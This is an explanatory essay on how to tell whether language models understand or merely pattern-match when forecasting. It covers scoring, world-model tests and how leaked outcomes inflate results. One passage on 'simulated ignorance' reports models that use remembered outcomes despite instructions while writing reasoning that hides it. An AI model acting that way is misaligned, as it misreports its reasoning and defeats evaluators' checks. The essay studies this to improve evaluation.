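# How to tell understanding from pattern matching when language models reason about the future

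## What understanding and pattern matching predict differently

People now use large language models to forecast elections, economic figures, disease outbreaks and much else. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) let models search for news and asked them about events that came after their training. The leading models roughly matched the prices on Polymarket, a market where people bet money on such events. But a model can reach a good forecast in different ways. It may have seen the outcome in its training text, relied on how often such events usually happen, or reacted to a familiar phrase. Or it may have worked out the answer from an internal picture of the situation. Researchers tend to call this last way "understanding" and the others "pattern matching", and they disagree about whether language models ever understand in this sense.

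Take a town of 200 people where the running total of infections, counted once a week, goes 10, 20, 40, 80. The total doubles every week, so a doubling rule gives 160 for next week. The week after, it gives 320, which is impossible, because only 200 people live there. A forecaster who thinks about contagion would expect something else. Infected people pass the disease on only when they meet someone who hasn't had it, and by week four such people are getting scarce. The logistic model, which *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* describes as the simplest one with exponential growth that slows and levels off, puts this in one line:

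new infections = r × C × (1 − C/K)

C is the total so far, r is the growth rate, and K is the total at which the epidemic stops, here the whole town. Calculated one week at a time with r = 1.15 and K = 200, the total goes 10, 21, 42, 81, and then 136 and 186.

The two forecasts fit the first four weeks almost equally well. The doubling rule fits exactly, and the logistic model misses by at most two cases. More weeks of data would distinguish them. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* describes fitting exponential curves to simulated outbreaks that grew slightly slower than exponentially, and the fit got worse quickly as the growth phase went on. But forecasters have to commit before that data arrives, and so do people deciding whether to trust them.

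A quicker way to tell them apart is to change the situation and compare their predictions. Suppose the town vaccinates 60 of the 119 people still uninfected after week four, with a vaccine that works fully and immediately. The logistic model then predicts 108 for the following week instead of 136. The doubling rule still predicts 160, because it doesn't account for how many people can still catch the disease.

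The equation helps with the vaccine only if K stands for the people in the town and 1 − C/K for the share of them who can still fall ill. Someone without that understanding could fit the same S-shaped curve to the data, treat K as just another number to adjust, and have no idea what to do with the news about the vaccine. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate* classes the logistic model as "phenomenological", a term for curves that describe the shape of an epidemic and may have no realistic biological meaning.

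As a working definition, understanding means predicting from an internal model that tracks the states and causes that determine the outcome. Pattern matching means predicting from surface regularities, such as familiar wording or past frequency, that may or may not track those causes. A surface regularity can still work for a time, as doubling does for the first few weeks of a contagion. Researchers often use "world model" to mean a representation of a system's possible states and how one leads to the next.

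### From text to a probability

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through many layers. Some parts of each layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and other parts combine that information or add facts the network stored during training. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final activations into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this process in more detail.

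The forecast is a number that the model writes in its answer, not one of those next-token probabilities. If the answer contains "I estimate a 20% chance", researchers usually record 0.2, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes. A typical prompt, from *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), contains the title of an event, its closing time, an excerpt from the rule that will settle the question and a list of possible outcomes. The model has to give a rationale of two or three sentences and a probability for each outcome. Since the probability is text, it tends to be a round number. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models which state probabilities this way use fewer than 100 distinct values.

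A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The answer to a forecasting question has to come out after the cutoff, or the model could remember it. One of Wang and colleagues' questions, posed as of July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The second quarter was already over by then, but answering still counts as forecasting because the statistics office did not publish its figure until August 13. If anything published after July 1 reached the model, through its training or a search result, that would be temporal leakage, and a good score would no longer be evidence of foresight.

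### Base rates, Brier scores and calibration

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases. A forecaster who knows that about a third of similar questions end in "yes" can answer 33% every time without reading any of them.

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over N questions:

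Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Say a model gives a 90% chance to a central bank raising rates, 60% to a bill passing and 20% to a minister resigning, and only the rate rise happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to a score of about 0.137. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Answering one third each time, the base rate in this small set, would have scored 0.222, though nobody could have known that base rate in advance.

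Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by writing down the probability it actually holds. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. For example, if a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely, writing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Three questions are too few to measure it. Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten equal bands of probability, compare the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more forecasts. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who always gives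 the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports the opposite pattern in three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. They told true from false better than chance but still scored worse than answering 50% every time, mostly because of poor calibration.

A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, splits the Brier score along these lines:

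Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a small value is good. Resolution measures discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide between yes and no, which the forecaster can't influence. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always answers 5% scores 0.0475, which looks much better than 0.25 but takes no insight.

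*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six models with a constant base-rate forecast on resolved Polymarket questions. On questions from after the models' training, the constant forecast scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of at most 0.033, and the smallest model in the study did worse than the constant. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and answered without search, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems, but a base-rate forecast is still the right comparison to make.

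### Why a good score does not settle it

A model that beats the base rate is taking something useful from each question, but it could be relying on many shallow cues, each a little better than chance.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how far accuracy can mislead. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 slots high, players drop discs until the board is full. Columns are so rarely full that a program choosing one at random, with no information about the board, suggests a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. By that measure, the program looks close to a perfect model of the game.

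Vafa and colleagues then found something similar in real networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Yet when the researchers reconstructed a street map from a network's routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced the network trained on shortest routes to take a random detour at 1% of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

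Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not recovered the map. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that they and a colleague, Freitas, recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from such a network's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that places the taxi on the map, which becomes unreliable on trips unlike those in training. If that is right, the network had a good map but used it badly. A developer would then want to fix that mechanism rather than the map, but could not have learned this from the network's near-perfect accuracy or its failures on detours.

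### Rival accounts of understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the account closest to the working definition above. A system understands some property of a target, such as the number of infections in a town, if it meets four conditions. First, it contains a part that works as an adequate model of the target. Second, that part tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to things in the world, much as K has to connect to the residents of the town. Fourth, the system itself uses the model to derive its predictions.

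The condition about memorising has a mathematical side. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest plain listing of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D|H) the length of whatever remains to be specified once the hypothesis is in place. The hypothesis captures some regularity only if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

A lookup table fails this test because it grows with every new example. But compression alone isn't enough. In the town example, "start at 10 and double" is shorter than the logistic model and fits the four weeks better. Freeborn therefore also requires that the regularity hold when irrelevant features of the situation change, and treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands its target better the more it compresses the target's stable structure and the wider the range of changes it withstands. On this view, Newton understood planetary orbits better than Kepler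 did.

Freeborn intends the account to be thin, and develops it on small networks with well-defined targets. For language models, Freeborn thinks we should first ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. Forecasting is mostly about the world, but a model that misreads the question fails for a reason unrelated to its understanding of the world.

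Deflationists deny that language models understand anything. On their view, as Beckmann and Queloz describe it, a model keeps a vast and sophisticated tally of which words follow which. It continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" because that word often comes next, without any understanding of pets. The extreme case is "Blockhead", a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The view is partly right, because language models do memorise passages word for word and pick up word-sequence statistics and shallow shortcuts.

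The weak step is inferring how a network works from how it was trained, because training it to predict the next token leaves open how it does so. Beckmann and Queloz point to small networks that seemed for a long time only to memorise their training examples, then, after much more training, abruptly began to get unseen examples right. As they did so, the networks typically became simpler inside, whereas storing more counts would have made them more complicated.

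Queloz and Beckmann also give an argument that doesn't depend on any experiment. Suppose a doctor receives a surprising diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to rely on it. Even if she agrees with the deflationist that the model only matches patterns, she still needs to distinguish patterns that follow the causes of the disease from patterns in how medical writers phrase things, because patterns of phrasing may well fail on an unusual case. A 95% score on a medical benchmark won't tell her which kind the model relies on, since it could have reached that score through shortcuts. When she makes this distinction, she is using the concept of understanding, even if she calls it something else.

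This argument seems right. It gives a reason to distinguish understanding from pattern matching, but no reason to think that any particular model understands. A deflationist could accept every test that follows and still call a model that passes a "structure-tracking pattern matcher". The choice of label makes no difference to someone who has to decide whether to rely on a forecast.

On other views, understanding comes in several kinds, and a model can have some without the others. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual understanding, understanding of the state of the world, and understanding of principles. In the town, a model with conceptual understanding would treat "infected", "caught the virus" and "tested positive" as roughly the same thing. A model that understands the state of the world would represent that 80 of the 200 residents have had the disease, and update that number when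 it changes. A model that understands the principle would represent that new infections depend on how many people are left to infect.

In their later paper they add that language models typically run many mechanisms side by side, some good and some crude, which together produce the answer. They therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its best mechanisms are) from its hold (how reliably those mechanisms control the answer). A model might contain a good account of contagion and still answer 160 because a doubling shortcut outweighs it.

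### Predictions that an evaluator can test

These accounts differ in many ways, but they roughly agree on what a forecaster with a working internal model should do. The table compares the contagion model with the doubling rule after week four.

| Change or question | Contagion model | Doubling rule |
|---|---|---|
| The report reads "120 of the 200 residents are still uninfected" instead of "80 have been infected" | 136 infections next week, as before | 240, if the rule doubles the latest number in the text |
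| The town vaccinates 60 uninfected people | 108 | 160, as before |
| How many people will be infected in two weeks, and how many uninfected? | 186 and 14 | 320 and minus 120 |
| The same disease has infected 80 people in a village of 100 | Just under 100 next week | 160 |
| An experimenter halves the forecaster's internal figure for uninfected people | The forecast falls to about 108 | There is no such figure to change |

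The contagion model forecasts from the state of the town, so two descriptions of the same state should lead to the same forecast. Vafa and colleagues state this precisely for systems with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories that end in the same state must allow the same continuations, and for any two different states there is some continuation that only one of them allows. Freeborn writes the requirement of matching forecasts as p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)), where p̂ is the prediction of system S, ω is a situation and π is a change that shouldn't matter. Freeborn concedes that the choice of which changes shouldn't matter depends on what one wants to predict.

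Stability across descriptions is not evidence of understanding on its own, because a model that answers 30% to every question is perfectly stable. An evaluator also has to change something that should affect the forecast and check that the forecast moves in the right direction by a sensible amount. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Vafa and colleagues trained one of their taxi networks on random walks through the city. It was nearly perfect at telling different states apart, but for about half the states it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike.

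The change must be to a cause of the outcome. Vaccination campaigns often start where an outbreak is bad, so in news text the word "vaccination" may well appear alongside high case numbers. A forecaster that matches patterns could therefore raise its forecast of cases when told that the town has begun vaccinating. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, which Freeborn uses, P(outcome | X = x) is the probability of an outcome when one observes that X has the value x, and P(outcome | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x. Only a forecaster that tracks causes can be expected to get the second probability right when the two differ.

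If all of a model's forecasts come from one internal picture, they should also be consistent with each other. The probability of more than 150 infections can't exceed the probability of more than 100, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Queloz and Beckmann count this kind of coherence among the marks of understanding. Clear incoherence suggests that different questions trigger different mechanisms, but coherence is only weak evidence of understanding, since a table of base rates is coherent too.

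Pattern matching is less likely to produce correct answers in unfamiliar settings. Someone who understands how a disease spreads through a town can say something sensible about a village of 100, and perhaps about how a rumour spreads, whereas a rule that relies on a coincidence in the training examples will fail where that coincidence is absent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports that calibration transferred from one scientific domain to another but discrimination did not. A plausible explanation is that suitable caution transfers easily while knowledge of what causes outcomes does not, so improved calibration in a new field is weak evidence of understanding.

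The remaining prediction is that if a model forecasts from an internal picture, the relevant quantities should be somewhere in its activations, and changing them should change the answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe a test of this by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The prompt described a patient 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia, which the prompt had not named. The researchers found features for preeclampsia that fed into this answer. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "decreased appetite", which fits the rival diagnosis, a bile duct disease.

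Finding the information in a network's activations is not enough by itself, because a probe (a small, separately trained classifier) may be able to read a quantity that the network never uses. Freeborn's account excludes such cases by requiring that the system itself derive its prediction from the model. To test whether the network uses the quantity, the experimenter has to intervene. Even then, a null result is hard to interpret, since Queloz and Beckmann cite networks in which other mechanisms take over when one is switched off.

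Failure on any of these tests is evidence against understanding, though usually not proof. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Cheating or memorised answers would explain that better than a grasp of arithmetic. But the paper warns that a single failure often has a more ordinary cause. Language models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic errors about probability, and nobody concludes that they can't reason about it. The evidence against understanding is stronger when failures form the pattern that a particular shortcut would produce, such as a forecast of exactly 160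 with and without the vaccine.

### One domain at a time

If a model is a mixture of mechanisms, the question "does it understand?" has no single answer, and the forecasting results also suggest this. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored best on geopolitics, with a Brier score of 0.102, and worst on sports, with 0.205. For the newer Opus 4.6, geopolitics was the worst category, at 0.229. These numbers are weak evidence, because there were only 34 geopolitics questions and every forecaster gets a lower (better) score in a category where most answers are "no". Still, it would be odd to treat their average as a measure of the model's understanding of the future.

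The kind of task matters as well as the subject. Queloz and Beckmann cite a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then, completing a poem in that scheme, ended a line with "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked directly, it said that the two words don't rhyme. Similarly, a model that writes a fine paragraph on why epidemics slow down may not use any of it when asked for a number. The conditions also matter, because a model that has to answer at once has less room to use what it has learned than one that can write out its reasoning first. An evaluator therefore has to say which subject, kind of question and conditions a verdict covers, and test the model again outside them.

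## Ruling out remembered outcomes

A model that remembers how something turned out can forecast it accurately without understanding the situation, so an evaluator should rule out memory first. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its stated cutoff, but only 40% of quarters after the cutoff. The 40% is a rough figure because only a handful of those quarters had passed, but the drop is hard to explain without memory.

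### How outcomes reach the model

A model can learn an outcome most directly from its training data. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users that later information may be missing, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a cutoff doesn't guarantee the model has no later information. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o first responded that it had no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping in 2023. When they wrote in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. News of the meeting came out only on November 8, but the press had discussed a November visit in October, so the date may have been a guess.

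*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, warns that cutoffs can also vary by subject. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for US Federal Reserve statements and minutes. The latest one they found was from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Starting from the release date is safer, because a model's weights normally stay fixed from then on, though its system prompt may still contain later facts.

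A model that searches the web can find the outcome there. Evaluators usually restrict the search to pages dated before the forecast, but publishers edit pages without changing the date, and old articles carry sidebars with current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched pages dated January to September 2024 for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the prize.

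The ranking of results may leak information too. A search for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 returned an article on the Electoral College, although the date had no special link to US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. These examples suggest a leak but don't prove one, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 for comparison.

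In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and fetched about 100 date-filtered pages for each. A language model graded the pages, agreeing with human graders about 76% of the time. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some leaks were hard to spot. For example, one page listed US–Iran conflicts up to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settles whether there would be one by 2024.

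El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, forecast 93 questions from after its training cutoff. Badly leaking documents improved its Brier score from 0.244 to 0.108, while leak-free documents improved it only to 0.242. Every question had a page that gave the answer, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

Even a model with no access to later text can sometimes work out the answer from the fact that someone is asking. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects resolved questions and includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025, and the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, and who can grade the prediction only if the answer is already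 "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on the dataset that included this question. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which evaluators could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

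### Telling a model to forget

If a model could disregard part of its training data when instructed to, decades of past events could serve as test questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and nine models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. About 200 questions resolved before the earliest cutoff, so the answers were probably in every model's training data. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. A model that followed this instruction should do about equally well on both sets.

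The instruction closed 48% of the overall gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy press coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress than knowledge of company figures.

They also compared three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length with six that were not. The table shows the gap that remained with the instruction in place and the results of an automated check of the written reasoning.

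| Under the instruction | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining gap when reasoning first | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Written reasoning without references to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Written reasoning without logical faults | 99.4% | 96.7% |

The reasoning models leaked more, but their reasoning showed slightly fewer signs of it. Li, Wang and colleagues think reinforcement learning teaches models to build a compliant argument for an answer they already have. They may be right, but the reasoning models may simply have remembered more, since their group included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro while the other included small models such as gpt-oss-20b. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning would have passed almost every forecast from either group.

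Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratification votes by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But it used the rate of past signings to estimate a 67% chance that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, and no country signed that month.

Newer questions may just be harder, so Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek wasn't simply the better forecaster, since it scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could have seen, at 0.23 against 0.21. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024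 and 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025.

Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard. The Metaculus community's predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' averages are probably from runs without the instruction, since the gaps were smaller with it. But even the smallest gap in the table is several times the human difference of 0.011.

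These checks make difficulty an unlikely explanation. They don't show that remembered outcomes explain the whole difference, because a model with a later cutoff also has more recent background information. DeepSeek's training data may have included more about the situation in October 2024 than GPT-5.1's did, which would help with a question about December even if the data didn't contain the answer.

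Models may also fail to obey because they are unsure when events happened. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked GPT-4.1 to put random lists of US presidents in chronological order. Its order was entirely correct for 36% of the lists of ten and for none of the lists of thirty. GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes. Since reasoning models had the larger gaps in the forecasting study, a poor grasp of dates is probably not the main obstacle.

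Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still recognized it as the furniture company Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018.

### Measuring leakage

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to a human crowd. A model's training data is more informative about the months close to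 its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage.

To state the problem precisely, let m be the model's average error on questions from before its cutoff, and m₀ the error it would have made with legitimate information only. The inflation is

B = m₀ − m

An evaluator can estimate m from the scores, but not m₀. If m is 0.11, m₀ could be anything from 0.11 to 1, and B anything from 0 to 0.89. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate of m more precise but would not help estimate m₀, so the evaluator also needs an outside reference.

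One such reference is a known cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the training data, whereas memory of outcomes should stop abruptly. The method has four steps:

1. Collect questions that resolved in the months on either side of the model's cutoff, with the crowd's forecast c for each.
2. Score each forecast p as (c − y)² − (p − y)², where y is the outcome. A positive score means the model beat the crowd.
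3. Compare the scores just before the cutoff with those just after. A sudden drop suggests leakage.
4. Repeat the comparison at other dates, where no drop should appear.

The result applies only near the cutoff. To estimate inflation over a longer period, Zhang and Stadie compare the suspect model with a clean model, one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 from the older questions to the newer ones, and the clean model's worsens by 0.02. The clean model's change is due to the questions and to fading background knowledge, so the inflation B is the remaining 0.04. If the suspect model scored 0.15 on the older questions, its leakage-adjusted score is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19.

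This comparison works only if legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate in both models. Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 as the clean model in advance because its profile matched, and they found no significant inflation in any of five models. When they substituted the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the inflation estimate for one of the five, Qwen3.5, rose to 0.055.

A faint memory can distort a score almost as much as a clear one. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If b is the honest squared error, leakage then reduces it by

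b × w × (2 − w)

Suppose an event happens and the honest forecast was 40%, for a squared error of 0.36. Leakage that pulls the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5) raises it to 70% and cuts the error to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. Leakage lowers the error most on questions with surprising outcomes, where the honest forecast's error, b, is large. These are also the questions an evaluator would most like to use as evidence of insight.

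Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on leaks they had planted. They trained two copies of an open model on 95 million tokens of text that differed only in whether news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The jump test found the planted cutoff, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" overall and do worse on later questions. A jump is therefore better evidence that leakage exists than of its size.

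The results for current models were mostly negative. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with unrelated models. But when GPT-5.5 was compared with forecasts that two related models had made in real time, it showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 questions fell before that cutoff. The same kind of test found clear jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on dated programming problems, where contamination was already well documented.

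### Asking with only a date

Another approach tests memory directly by removing everything a model could reason from. Arunkumar and colleagues named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked models only whether the first estimate of US growth was above or below 2%. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen quarter above 2% than to a randomly chosen quarter below it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

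The comparison used ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text up to the end of a given year. He, Lv and colleagues had trained versions of it to follow instructions (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025). The version trained on text through 2011 scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on quarters from 2012 on, whose outcomes it could not have known. It apparently had biases about certain dates and periods that happened to match the outcomes. An evaluator who took 0.5 as the baseline would have mistaken the effect of those biases for memory.

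Seven modern open models scored from 0.66 to 0.83. Six clearly beat the 0.48 scored by a set-up that sent each question to a ChronoGPT version too old to know the answer. They probably remembered which years had strong growth. It was impossible to tell whether they remembered individual quarters, because few years had both strong and weak ones.

A similar question, whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, didn't work because one set of models that could not have known the answers still scored 0.79 on it. Arunkumar and colleagues could not identify why.

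They also tested a series of checkpoints, which are versions of one model with the same design and successive cutoffs. This avoids comparing a small dated model with a larger modern one. If memory matters, each checkpoint should do better on outcomes from before its cutoff than on later ones. Across five checkpoints, the differences in AUC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all were compatible with zero. The researchers also compared neighbouring checkpoints on outcomes that fell between their cutoffs, but each comparison had only 16 to 20 questions.

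The final test was whether memory improved actual estimates of growth, made in real time from economic data and the Federal Reserve's documents. Models that could have seen the outcomes did between 0.9% worse and 3.4% better than the ChronoGPT set-up. With 150 estimates covering 50 quarters, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.8% to 13.1%. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so by a rough calculation, detecting a 3.4% difference would take about seven times as many quarters, or more than eighty years of data.

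Forecasting questions are more plentiful, but detecting small effects still takes a large sample. Zhang and Stadie had 1,646 questions, and their comparisons of current models could detect inflation of about 0.05 at best. To detect 0.01, roughly the effect of one leaked document per question, they would need about 25 times as many questions.

### Why finding no memory does not prove there is none

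An inflation of 0.05 would be large in practice, because no model in Li, Li and Cong's test on Polymarket questions beat the constant base-rate forecast by more than 0.033. Leakage could therefore account for an advantage of that size without Zhang and Stadie's tests detecting it. They say that a negative result puts an upper limit on leakage but does not certify that a model is free of it.

The wording of questions can also hide signs that a model remembers the answers. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no drop in scores after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers. Their scores did drop on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Rephrasing programming problems with a language model, without changing their solutions, also removed a drop that earlier work had found. Many forecasting datasets contain questions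 written by language models, so a steady score across the cutoff is weak evidence that these datasets are free of leakage.

Asking a model outright what happened has similar limits. GPT-4o answered that it had no knowledge of the Biden–Xi meeting until the system prompt was changed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model remembers, since another prompt might bring out more. The problem affects *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models keep to a stated cutoff. For questions about single events, *ExAnte* first asks the model for the outcome without any restriction and counts only the questions the model gets right. That makes sense for measuring how often models break the cutoff, but a model could fail the recall question and still forecast better because of a partial memory.

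*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's written rationale into claims, dating each one and keeping only those from before the cutoff. This shows which information leaked, and the loss of accuracy after filtering indicates roughly how much it mattered. But the method can only examine what the model writes, and Li, Wang and colleagues found leakage behind reasoning that mentioned nothing from after the cutoff.

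### What the remedies cost

It is usually better to prevent leakage than to measure it afterwards. The main options have different costs and leave different problems.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about events that haven't happened yet | Months or years of waiting | Whether a good score comes from understanding or from base rates and other people's forecasts |
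| Saved copies of web pages from before the outcome | Collecting pages in advance, and new questions for each new model | The model's own memory, and bias from present-day search rankings |
| Models trained only on text up to a date | Training a new model for each date | Errors in document dates, and how a stronger model would do |

Asking about events that have not happened yet is the only remedy that rules out every way a model could have seen the answer, since nobody has written it down. However, the model may be obsolete by the time enough questions resolve. Evaluators can shorten the wait by asking about events a few weeks away, but then they learn little about longer forecasts.

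Saved pages allow much faster tests. El Lahib and colleagues recommend them over date-filtered search but did not test them. They describe a system by the company FutureSearch that stores pages before a question resolves and later lets the model see only those pages. The system still uses Google's current rankings to choose among them, so a page that became important afterwards may appear too high. The questions must also be about events after the model's training cutoff, because saved pages don't remove what the model learned in training. Some of the collection therefore becomes unusable for testing each new model with a later cutoff.

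Training a model only on old text removes most of its knowledge of later events, but also makes it less capable. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, using about 2,000 hours of GPU time for each. With 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), these models are tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) went up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. They argue that avoiding leakage now reduces performance very little, but their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 58.5% for one a quarter of the size.

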